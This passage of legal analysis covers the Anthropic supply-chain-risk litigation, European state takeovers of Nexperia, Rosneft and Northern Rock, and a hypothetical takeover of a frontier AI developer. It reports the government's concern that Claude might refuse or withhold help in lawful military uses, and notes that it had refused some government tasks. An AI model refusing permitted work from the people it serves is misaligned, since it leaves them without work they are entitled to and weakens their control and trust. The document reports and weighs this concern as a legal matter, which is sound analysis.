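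The government argued that a dispute over contract terms was not speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had been discussing how far any government should use frontier AI, which is a matter of great public concern even when it comes up in a negotiation. Most of the evidence of motive came from the officials themselves. Both posts attacked the company's ideology, and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

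Hegseth's lawyers said he would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without going public. But they had also told Lin that, whatever rights the contract gave the department, it feared secret changes to Claude, and she took this to mean that accepting the clause would not have saved the company. Anthropic had imposed the same two limits for two years while the Pentagon raised the company's clearances and praised its product. Nobody in the department had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

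Lin also pointed out that the penalties came one day after Amodei's public statement. That timing is weaker evidence, since Hegseth had set the date before Amodei wrote the statement. The posts are much more convincing, because a department that only wanted a different supplier had no need to announce a boycott of the old one.

Governments have more latitude over the speech of their employees and contractors. Under the test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a court weighs the speech against the government's interest in running its operations efficiently. Lin held that this test did not apply, because telling private companies to stop dealing with each other is an exercise of sovereign power, not a contracting decision. She added that Anthropic would have won under *Pickering* too. A developer whose property the government had seized could more easily make the same sovereign-power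 argument, but it would still have to prove that its speech motivated the seizure. It would have far less evidence of that motive if officials said nothing on social media and cited a laboratory test as their reason.

### Process before the ban

On the right to be heard, Lin relied heavily on the D.C. Circuit's ruling for the lidar maker Hesai nine days earlier. That court had looked for both damage to reputation and the loss of a legal right. The Supreme Court had found both in *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), where officials could post a person's name as an excessive drinker and so bar others from selling that person liquor. Lin found both here too, because the government had officially treated Anthropic as an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

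Notice would probably have made a difference. The main danger described in Michael's memo was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's executives explained in sworn statements that this was impossible, because the company cannot reach a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and a deployed model does not change by itself. Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the department would test before using. The government offered no evidence against this and eventually stopped defending its claim, but Anthropic learned the basis for its designation only after it sued.

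The government argued that a chance to object afterwards was enough. Lin accepted that officials can sometimes act first, for instance when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. She saw no such urgency here because the models in use had been tested, the department decided when to install any new one, and Hegseth had allowed six months for the transition.

### The statute, the procedure and the reasons

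Anthropic also challenged Hegseth's actions under the Administrative Procedure Act. His order to contractors was the easiest to challenge because the government conceded that no statute allowed it. The government's lawyers argued instead that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. Lin replied that Hegseth had never withdrawn the order and that contractors had every reason to obey it.

The designation raised a harder question about the meaning of § 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts. A supplier that openly insists on a contract term, and offers to leave if the customer objects, is doing nearly the opposite of sabotage. The government asked her to defer to Hegseth's prediction that Anthropic might turn to sabotage later. She said that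 even the greatest deference could not make up for the lack of any reason to suspect it.

Hegseth had also skipped parts of the procedure. The statute required him to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to discuss those measures in his notices to Congress. He sent six identical notices with no such discussion. The department's regulations also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He said a reorganisation had given his office the job, but nobody had changed the regulation. Lin refused to treat these lapses as harmless, because Congress had replaced a contractor's usual hearing with internal checks in § 3252.

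Finally, she found the designation arbitrary and capricious because the stated reasons looked contrived. Michael had produced his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic might well shut off Claude during an operation, but he did not repeat this in a second statement a week later. Meanwhile, other officials were discussing how the government could use Mythos, the company's newest model. These details are a problem for the government under any legal theory, because officials do not usually seek new contracts with a company they believe would sabotage them.

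### Why the ultra vires claim failed

Anthropic lost on only one legal theory, its claim that Trump had acted ultra vires because neither a statute nor the Constitution let him order every agency to stop using one company's products. The same argument had defeated Truman in *Youngstown*, the steel case, and Lin began her analysis with that decision.

But Anthropic had not developed this argument. It cited four procurement statutes as examples without claiming that the president had violated any of them. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a claim that the president exceeded his authority under a statute is not automatically a claim that he violated the Constitution. Anthropic therefore had to show that he had clearly gone beyond any constitutional authority he had, and Lin held that passing references to the statutes and to Congress's control of spending were not enough.

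The argument's failure here is little evidence of how it would fare in a takeover. A president who tells his own agencies what software to use can at least claim to be managing the executive branch. Truman could not claim that when he seized the steel mills, nor could a president who sent officials into a private data centre.

Losing the claim also did Anthropic little harm, as the company had not sued Trump himself. Lin could still stop the agencies from carrying out his post because doing so violated the First and Fifth Amendments. She also held that nine departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department, had broken a separate rule that agencies may issue orders only as the law authorises. She found that Anthropic was entitled to have the § 3252 designation set aside and to a permanent injunction, and she refused the government's request to suspend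 the injunction for a week.

### The stay refused in Washington

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the § 4713 designation while the court considered the case. On 8 April, thirteen days after Lin's injunction, three judges refused. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that they decided only that the balance of harms did not favour the company, not whether the designation was lawful.

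The judges accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover its lost revenue from the government even if it won, but they thought the harm to the government was greater. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during an active military conflict. This resembles the reasoning in the Navy sonar case. A developer whose weights the government had taken could claim much more than financial harm, but it should expect judges to weigh that harm against the military's needs in the same way.

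The judges sped up the case and heard argument on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* opinion in 2014, said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

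### Katsas's reading of "manipulate"

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined him. According to the National Law Review, the decision depended on the definition of a supply chain risk in § 4713, which differs from the one Lin had applied. The § 4713 definition covers anyone, not only an adversary, who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product.

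Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" had to mean something hostile, like the words before it. Katsas held that manipulating a thing does not always imply bad intent, and gave the word a neutral dictionary sense, "arrange, operate, or control". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes this passage from the company's later petition. The law therefore depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and Anthropic controls how Claude works by training it not to do certain things. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

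The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited times Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic later fixed those problems.

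Katsas rejected the rest of the company's case as well:

- **Less intrusive measures.** Hegseth could reasonably prefer a "clean break" to a slow and costly review of every system that used Claude. Anthropic objected that the designation branded it a national security threat. Katsas thought an ordinary termination for the same reasons would have been just as damaging, and noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.
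- **Process.** Hegseth had found an urgent national security interest, and the government had a legitimate need to act quickly, so a chance to object afterwards was sufficient. The petition says that the majority also treated any procedural failings as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision.
- **Speech.** The department excluded Anthropic because it rejected the "all lawful uses" clause. It had put up with the company's advocacy for years, and it had gone on seeking a deal after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI.

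### Henderson's dissent

Henderson relied on the rule that when a list of specific words ends in a general phrase, judges usually read the phrase to cover only things of the same kind. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" describe hostile acts, so she would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to deliberate subversion or deceit. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith.

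The National Law Review makes the same point with ordinary software. A provider that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills could "deny" the government the use of a product, and any developer that sends out updates could "manipulate" one. If those abilities are enough to meet the definition, it excludes almost nobody. The real limits on Hegseth's power are then the findings he must make about necessity and alternatives, and judges tend to defer to such findings.

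Henderson seems to have the better reading. Congress would have had little reason to write "maliciously" before one verb if a later word in the same list covered innocent conduct too. Katsas can answer that Congress replaced "adversary" and "subvert", which it had used in § 3252, with broader words. That is a serious argument, but Congress might have made the same change to cover careless suppliers as well as hostile ones, without meaning to cover every supplier that designs its own product.

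### The case for excluding Anthropic

Hegseth's post makes the government's position look weaker than it is. Nobody can yet predict from a large model's weights how it will behave in every situation, and testers can check only the situations they think of. Training determines what a model refuses to do, and Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow values the company has chosen. Anthropic also believes that some lawful military uses are wrong. The Pentagon had to consider whether a future version might pass every test and then withhold help when soldiers were depending on it, which would endanger them whatever the company's motives.

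This concern extends to contractors. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a podcast interview in which Michael said that Boeing was welcome to use Claude to build airliners but not fighter jets, because he could not trust what the model might produce. If the Pentagon had only ended its own contract, the companies that design its weapons could still have used Claude. Lin answered that Michael's memo did not mention this problem and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to deal with it. That is a good answer to Michael's memo, but another official could write a stronger memo.

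Another argument, based on democracy, is that voters choose the president, Congress decides what the armed forces may lawfully do, and a company has no mandate to add its own rules. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, was the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government before the three judges. Its lawyer Joel Thayer objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had once said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If so, a military commander would understandably want another supplier.

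All this amply justifies refusing to buy Claude, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could do so. It less clearly justifies calling Anthropic a security risk. The government conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so a fear of hidden refusals applies to every developer that trains its models to refuse anything. The government therefore had to explain what made Anthropic different. It said it did not trust the company, partly because of the company's public statements, which again raised the First Amendment issue.

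### Where the two courts really disagree

Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252. The two rulings are indeed compatible on the meaning of a supply chain risk, but on several other questions they are not:

| Question | Lin | Katsas | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No | Different statutes |
| Could officials act before giving notice? | No, there was no urgency | Yes, they needed to act quickly | Partly the statutes, mostly a different view of the urgency |
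| Did procedural failings matter? | Yes, Hegseth might have changed his mind | No, he would have decided the same way | Different statutes, but also real disagreement |
| Had Hegseth dealt properly with less intrusive measures? | No, he only asserted that none would do | Yes, he could choose a clean break | Mostly real disagreement |
| Was the exclusion a punishment for speech? | Yes | No | Partly the measures under review, mostly real disagreement |

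The disagreement about speech matters most for other developers. Katsas had an easier task than Lin because he was reviewing only the § 4713 designation, while Lin was also reviewing the two posts, which can't be read as ordinary procurement decisions. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same quarrel, and both judges had to explain why the department kept negotiating. Katsas concluded that the department held no grudge against Anthropic for its opinions. Lin thought that officials were punishing the company in public while still hoping for a private deal.

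Lin's account fits the sequence of events better. A contract dispute explains why the Pentagon would end a contract, but not why Michael's memo dwelt on the company's behaviour in the press. Katsas is more convincing about the years before 2026, when Anthropic criticised military uses of AI and kept winning government work.

Albergotti offers another possible motive. On 4 March a news site published an internal memo in which Amodei had attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI, and people familiar with the matter told Albergotti that its publication spurred the administration to carry out its threat. But Hegseth had signed the designations the day before, so Lin gave the memo no weight.

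The judges also interpreted Anthropic's financial success differently. Lin thought growth after March proved little, because her injunction had removed most of the threat. But the § 4713 designation remained in force throughout that period, and the company's value still rose sharply. This suggests that the boycott of contractors and the government-wide ban, which Lin had blocked, were the more dangerous measures.

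Katsas's ruling on process is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's decision for Hesai five weeks earlier, which required a specific reason for withholding notice. The best way to distinguish the two cases is that § 4713 has its own procedure for urgent cases, which Hegseth had invoked. If that distinction is enough, officials can avoid a hearing by declaring a matter urgent, at least when judges accept the declaration. Hegseth's declaration is hard to accept because of the six-month transition.

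Katsas's decision also matters more in practice. No other court has to follow Lin's ruling, because it came from a trial court. Congress sends challenges under § 4713 straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Katsas's reading of "manipulate" will govern them wherever the company is based, unless the full court or the Supreme Court rejects it. This gives a future defence secretary who wants to exclude a developer an obvious reason to choose § 4713.

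### The rehearing petition and the other appeal

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government only had to win once. After the September ruling, the Pentagon could continue removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Civilian agencies can still use it, as can contractors for unrelated business. Some contractors may drop it entirely, because it is hard to say whether an accounting tool built on Claude is part of performing a military contract.

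On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. The Vanguard USA reports that Anthropic accuses the majority of turning a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's rules on notice, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored plain evidence of retaliation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed which threats it meant.

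Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models. On 18 November the government told the court that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). This claim is hard to reconcile with a reading of § 4713 that could cover most software suppliers, though the government can say that no other supplier has yet complained.

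Full courts rarely rehear cases. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) nevertheless thinks the full D.C. Circuit is likely to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

When Lin gave judgment in the California case in August, the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold in the Ninth Circuit because both sides had asked to wait for the Washington ruling. Her final judgment replaced that injunction, so the government would now have to overturn the judgment to restore the § 3252 designation. It has less reason to hurry while the § 4713 designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon.

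## Nexperia, Rosneft and Northern Rock: takeovers contested in European courts

The British government nationalised the bank Northern Rock in 2008. Germany took control of the German subsidiaries of Rosneft, a Russian oil company, in 2022, and the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in 2025. The owners went to court in all three cases and have lost almost every important ruling. One reason is that the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all three countries, lets a government pay less for property than the Fifth Amendment does. Nexperia's owner also faced a court that can itself remove a company's management.

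### A veto over Nexperia's decisions

Nexperia makes simple, older types of chip that carmakers use in large numbers. Its factories in Germany and Britain produce silicon wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut, package and test them. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

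On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law that no government had used before, according to taz's *Konflikt um Chiphersteller Nexperia*. Two weeks later he explained the order in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), accusing Zhang of moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned. The order let the minister block any decision that could harm Nexperia's production capacity, know-how or survival. It could last no more than a year and did not interfere with ordinary production, and anyone affected could lodge an objection.

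In a second letter from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken, Karremans denied having taken control of Nexperia and described the state as a supervisor. The order is a borderline case of a takeover, because he could stop the company's owner, Wingtech, from moving or closing a factory but could not run the company or tell it what to make. This power is much like the U.S. government's golden share in U.S. Steel, except that Wingtech had not agreed to it.

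The timing suggests the ministry had another motive. Van Gerven (2025) reports in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* that the ministry acted one day after it became clear that new US export restrictions would cover Nexperia. Zhang had resisted changes that would have let the company qualify as fully Dutch and avoid the restrictions. Karremans said he had acted without instructions from any other country. Both accounts could be true, since the restrictions also gave Zhang a reason to move assets out of Europe quickly.

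China responded on 4 October with export controls on Nexperia's Chinese sites. Chip supplies ran short, and Honda had to halt production of some cars, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. He wrote that China appeared to be granting export licences again, that a suspension would help the talks, and that Nexperia showed no sign of continuing the conduct that had worried him. The company still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites.

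Wingtech had also brought a legal challenge to the government's intervention (Jha 2025), but pressure from Beijing led the government to suspend the order within about seven weeks. An American developer has no foreign government to apply such pressure on its behalf.

### The Enterprise Chamber removes the chief executive

The suspension did not give Nexperia back to Wingtech, because the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes inside companies, had already removed Zhang in a separate case. The chamber can order an investigation if it finds valid reasons to doubt that a company is well run, and it can take immediate measures before anyone has proved mismanagement. Several of Nexperia's directors asked for an investigation on 1 October, the day after the minister's order.

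The Chamber first acted without hearing Zhang. The law firm AMS Advocaten's *Nexperia* explains that the judges thought they had to freeze the situation until they could hold a proper hearing a few days later. They saw a conflict of interest in Zhang's instruction that Nexperia place orders worth €200 million with a Chinese company, and they also found the company's governance lacking. For the duration of the case the Chamber:

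- suspended Zhang as a director;
- appointed a temporary non-executive director with a casting vote;
- transferred all of the shares except one to an administrator.

In February 2026 the Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept these measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's public statement, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, denies that the transfer was an expropriation. Yuching Holding, the company through which Wingtech owns Nexperia, still owned the shares and had lost its voting majority only for the duration of the case. The judges left it one share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and get information.

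The Chamber also stated that the minister's order played no role in its decision. The order and the court's decision were legally separate, but each helped the other in practice. The Dutch state joined the case as an interested party, and its lawyers asked the judges to investigate and to keep the measures in place, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Staat pleit voor verlengen ingreep ondernemingskamer bij Nexperia*. One of the Chamber's concerns was that Nexperia had stopped keeping its agreements with the ministry. Karremans cited the court's measures as a reason he could safely suspend his order.

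The government therefore got most of what it wanted from a case it had not brought. Even if Wingtech had won completely against the minister, it would not have regained control of Nexperia. An owner in that position has to win both cases, and the arguments hardly overlap. For example, whether the minister had exceeded his powers under the Act had no bearing on whether Zhang had a conflict of interest.

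### What Wingtech argued, and where the dispute stands

At a hearing in January 2026, lawyers for Wingtech and Zhang described him as a successful businessman guiding Nexperia through geopolitical trouble, and said the government's move had taken Wingtech by surprise. The Chamber replied in February that Nexperia needed calm and managers who could work unhampered by the dispute with the shareholder. This reasoning is practical, but it puts an owner at a disadvantage, because the longer the owner fights for control, the more disruptive it looks.

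Wingtech and Zhang also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, arguing that the Chamber had denied them a fair trial. In June 2026 an advocate general, an independent adviser to the court, concluded that the Chamber had acted on correct legal grounds, Drimble's *Advocaat-generaal* (2026) reports. He thought its reasons were adequate and recommended rejecting Zhang's appeal, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Advocaat-generaal*. Such advice carries weight but does not bind the court.

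Wingtech has had one modest success in the Dutch courts. On 2 September a court in Arnhem allowed it to question Nexperia's directors under oath, but only about the repayment of a loan (Nieuws.nl, *Nexperia-eigenaar mag bestuurders onder ede verhoren*, 2026).

It has had more success in Chinese courts. In May 2026 it sued Nexperia and three Nexperia executives in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and the return of control. The court froze assets worth about 2.1 billion yuan, including Nexperia's stakes in Chinese subsidiaries that it had already lost control of. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*, the freeze runs until August 2029 and could block any settlement that divides up the Chinese business before then.

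The Enterprise Chamber responded on 11 November by ordering Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia, withdraw its claims in the Chinese case and refrain from enforcing a new Chinese order against Nexperia. Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

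The temporary measures may lead to a permanent change of ownership. The managers appointed by the Dutch court have proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations while outside investors take a majority of everything else. Wingtech calls this "in essence" an expropriation, as Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* reports. That complaint is much stronger than it would have been in October 2025. An administrator who votes the shares for a few months only keeps the company stable, but if Wingtech has to accept a minority stake to end the arrangement, it will have lost most of what it owned outside China.

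The wait has also hurt Wingtech's finances. Its revenue fell by 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and its auditor could not verify 57 percent of its assets, most of them in Nexperia businesses that Wingtech could not access.

Wingtech can also seek compensation through arbitration under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands. Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* reports that it is seeking up to $8 billion from the Dutch state. Only foreign investors can bring this kind of treaty claim, so an American developer could not bring one against its own government, though some of its foreign shareholders might.

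### Trusteeship over Rosneft's refineries

The German government took control of Rosneft's subsidiaries under section 17 of the Energy Security Act, which does not require a dispute among directors. It lets the economics ministry place a company that operates critical energy infrastructure under trusteeship if there is a concrete danger that the company will fail to do its job and that energy supplies will suffer.

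On 14 September 2022 the ministry transferred the voting rights in Rosneft Deutschland and RN Refining & Marketing to the Federal Network Agency, Germany's energy regulator. The two companies held stakes in three refineries. The one at Schwedt supplies north-eastern Germany, including Berlin's airport, according to *Redeker defends trusteeship over German Rosneft subsidiaries for Federal Government*, a notice from Redeker Sellner Dahs, the law firm that represented the ministry. Rosneft remained the legal owner of the shares but could no longer use them to control the management, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

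The ministry's case rested largely on the behavior of other businesses. After Russia invaded Ukraine, some went beyond what the sanctions required and refused to deal with the Rosneft companies at all. According to the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht), the ministry argued that this "overcompliance" put fuel supplies at risk. The ministry also wanted time to prepare Schwedt to run without Russian oil. A government could use similar reasoning about an AI developer that had broken no law, for instance if its cloud suppliers began refusing to work with it while hospitals still depended on its models.

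Rosneft's companies sued, arguing that the ministry had given them no hearing, had not properly explained its decision and had gone further than necessary. The court heard the case over four days and dismissed it on 14 March 2023, one day before the original six-month order was due to expire. It held that section 17 is compatible with the German constitution (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über inländische Tochterunternehmen des Rosneft-Konzerns*, 2023).

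German administrative law requires an authority to hear people before it interferes with their rights. But the authority may skip the hearing if an immediate decision appears necessary because delay would be dangerous or because the public interest requires speed. The court relied on that exception to excuse the missing hearing. An owner warned by a hearing could have used its votes, while it still had them, to move money out of the companies.

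The *Hesai* ruling leaves American officials a similar exception, and model weights are easy to copy, so a developer that relied only on its right to a prior hearing could well lose in either country.

The trusteeship over Rosneft's German subsidiaries has lasted far longer than six months. A chamber of Germany's Constitutional Court issued a decision in the dispute in November 2024, but the Bundesnetzagentur was still choosing the companies' managers in January 2026, according to its *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH*.

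Section 18 of the same Act also allows a stronger measure, expropriation. A bill that the Bundestag (2023) considered shortly after the judgment would let the state transfer assets out of a company in trusteeship, and its supporters presented this as the milder option. Verfassungsblog's *Rosneft am Ende?* (2023) argued that the judgment left many questions of constitutional, European and international law open. Rosneft's owners could reasonably ask, for example, when a temporary trusteeship that officials keep extending becomes an expropriation that the state has to pay for.

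### The European test for nationalisation

Article 1 of the First Protocol to the European Convention protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions. It allows a state to take property, including by nationalisation, in the public interest and under conditions laid down by law, but does not mention compensation.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg filled that gap in *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986). Britain had nationalised its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977 and valued them by what their shares would have been worth between September 1973 and February 1974. Sir William Lithgow and other former owners complained that the formula ignored three years of inflation and, for some companies, rapid growth. The court rejected their claims. It reasoned as follows:

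- Taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value is normally disproportionate, and so violates the Protocol.
- The Protocol does not guarantee full market value in every case. Economic reform or social justice may justify paying less.
- A national legislature is better placed than an international court to judge how to nationalise an industry and what to pay. Judges should accept its decision unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation".

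The first of these statements protects owners against outright confiscation. But the last makes that protection hard to enforce, because an owner has to show that no reasonable legislature could have chosen the formula, and a government can nearly always give some reason for its choice.

The Protocol also refers to the general principles of international law, which have traditionally required better compensation for foreigners. The court held in *Lithgow* that a state's own nationals cannot rely on these principles. A British owner of a British AI developer could therefore have less protection than a foreign investor in the same company.

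### How Northern Rock's shareholders got nothing

Northern Rock depended on borrowing in the money markets to fund its mortgages. When those markets froze in 2007, the Bank of England had to lend it emergency money. No private rescue worked, and in February 2008 Parliament passed the Banking (Special Provisions) Act, which allowed the Treasury to transfer the bank's shares to the state.

The Act and a compensation order provided for an independent valuer, who had to value Northern Rock as if the state had withdrawn all its financial support and the bank had gone into administration, a form of insolvency (The Hedge Fund Journal, *Assessing Lord Justice Burnton’s Decision*). The shares had last traded at 90 pence, but on those assumptions they were worth nothing.

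Two hedge funds, SRM and RAB, and representatives of about 150,000 smaller shareholders went to court over the assumptions used to value Northern Rock, but did not dispute its nationalisation. Their best argument was that central banks exist partly to lend to solvent banks in a panic, so investors count on that support when they buy any bank's shares. The assumptions excluded this support, and the shareholders argued that no investor had ever valued a bank that way.

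The High Court rejected the claim in February 2009, and the Court of Appeal agreed later that year. According to Maitland Chambers' case summary, *SRM Global Master Fund LP v Treasury Commisioners* (2009), the assumptions were meant to put shareholders in the position they would have been in without emergency support. The judges applied *Lithgow* and did not find that aim manifestly unreasonable.

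They also rejected the shareholders' other arguments. The regulators who had failed to spot the bank's weaknesses owed no duty to its shareholders, and no one had a reasonable expectation that the Bank of England would keep lending. Maitland Chambers' *R (on the application of SRM Global Master Fund LP & Ors)* (2009) records that the government's possible eventual profit was also irrelevant, because it did not affect what the company was worth on the day of nationalisation. This matches Justice Reed's approach to the seized coal mine.

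Dennis Grainger and other small shareholders then took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared their application inadmissible in *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012), without a full hearing on the merits. City AM's *Northern Rock shareholders lose legal fight* quotes the court's reasoning that letting shareholders keep value created by state support would encourage other banks to rely on similar rescues.

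This is a sound reason for paying nothing to the owners of a bank that survived only on public money, but it applies much less well to a company that did not need rescuing. If Parliament nationalised a profitable AI developer and told the valuer to assume that it had no computing power, the developer could argue that the state was excluding value the state had not created. The government's reply would be stronger if the developer had trained its models on a subsidised public supercomputer.

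### Can a court strike down the statute?

English courts cannot refuse to enforce an act of Parliament, whereas American federal courts can refuse to enforce an act of Congress that violates the Constitution. Irvine explains in *Rock and a Hard Place* that Northern Rock's shareholders asked only for a declaration that the compensation rules were incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Had they won, the rules would have stayed in force until Parliament or ministers changed them. The European Court of Human Rights can order a state to pay an owner but cannot annul a national law.

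Germany is closer to the United States, because its Constitutional Court can declare a statute void. The Dutch constitution forbids judges to review whether an act of parliament is constitutional, but they can refuse to apply an act that conflicts with a treaty such as the European Convention on Human Rights.

American courts' power to stop a taking is of limited use to owners, because under *Knick* a court will not normally block one if the owner can get compensation later. That power would matter most if Congress took over a developer and barred any payment, or used the takeover to punish the company.

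### How much does the state have to pay?

Under *Lithgow*, a price reasonably related to value is enough, whereas the Fifth Amendment normally requires full market value. American owners also benefit from having courts decide the compensation. In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), Congress had ordered the condemnation of a company's lock and dam and instructed that the price exclude its right to collect tolls. The Supreme Court refused to follow the instruction, holding that Congress could choose what to take but could not decide what compensation was just.

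Under *Monongahela*, Congress could not have copied the Northern Rock rules and required judges to accept the resulting valuation. But the shareholders might have got nothing in the United States either, since Judge Wheeler awarded zero damages in the AIG case without any statutory formula. *Monongahela* would help the owners of a healthy company far more, because a court that made its own valuation would find that they had lost something of value.

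US and European law differ more over temporary control. The US Supreme Court treated five months of government management at the Pewee coal mine as a taking. European judges often class temporary measures as control of the use of property, which sometimes allows the state to pay no compensation.

### Can a court itself remove the managers?

A US court would have found it very hard to do what the Enterprise Chamber did to Zhang. Delaware's Court of Chancery can remove a director only if another judgment has established disloyalty or a felony connected with the director's duties, and removal is needed to prevent irreparable harm. It can appoint a custodian when directors or shareholders are deadlocked, and a receiver when a company is insolvent. These powers do not let it take away a majority shareholder's votes in a solvent company on the ground that there are reasons to doubt how the company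 is run.

The Dutch procedure is open to directors, shareholders with a large enough stake, and a public prosecutor acting in the public interest. A Dutch government that wanted new management at an AI developer might therefore not need to issue an order itself. It could ask the prosecutor to apply, or support directors who had already applied. The founder would then have to defend how he ran the company after control of his votes had passed to someone else.

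## What a frontier AI developer could argue against a takeover triggered by capability

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest level for cyber capability in the company's own safety framework. The government left OpenAI in private hands, but it might not do so next time. A developer that makes such a report has already supplied much of the justification for a takeover triggered by capability, because officials no longer have to prove that the model is dangerous.

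Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the compensation example, announces that its newest model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. This capability meets the top danger level in its safety policy. Larkfield is American-owned and says it will keep the model on its own servers until it has better safeguards. Officials either distrust those safeguards or want the model for the armed forces, and they decide to take control.

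They could do this in five ways. The last column of the table is a judgment about Larkfield's chances of stopping each one in court. "Strong" means Larkfield would probably win, "contested" means either side could win, and "weak" means Larkfield would probably lose. No court has decided any of these questions for an AI model.

| Route | Larkfield's best ground | The government's best answer | Controlling case | Judgment |
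|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential order with no statute behind it | No law authorises it | The president has inherent power in a grave emergency | *Youngstown* (1952) | Strong |
| Compelled order under the Defense Production Act | The Act does not reach things a firm has never sold | The president may allocate materials and services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary | None; *Learning Resources* (2026) is the nearest | Contested for weights, weak for computing power |
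| Plant seizure under the Selective Service Act of 1948 | The law covers "articles or materials", and a hosted model is a service | Weights on a military server are an article | None; *Youngstown* is the nearest | Contested |
| New act with a capability trigger | The finding was unsound, or Larkfield had no hearing | Courts defer to Congress, and Larkfield reported the danger itself | *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) | Weak, though a claim for payment is contested |
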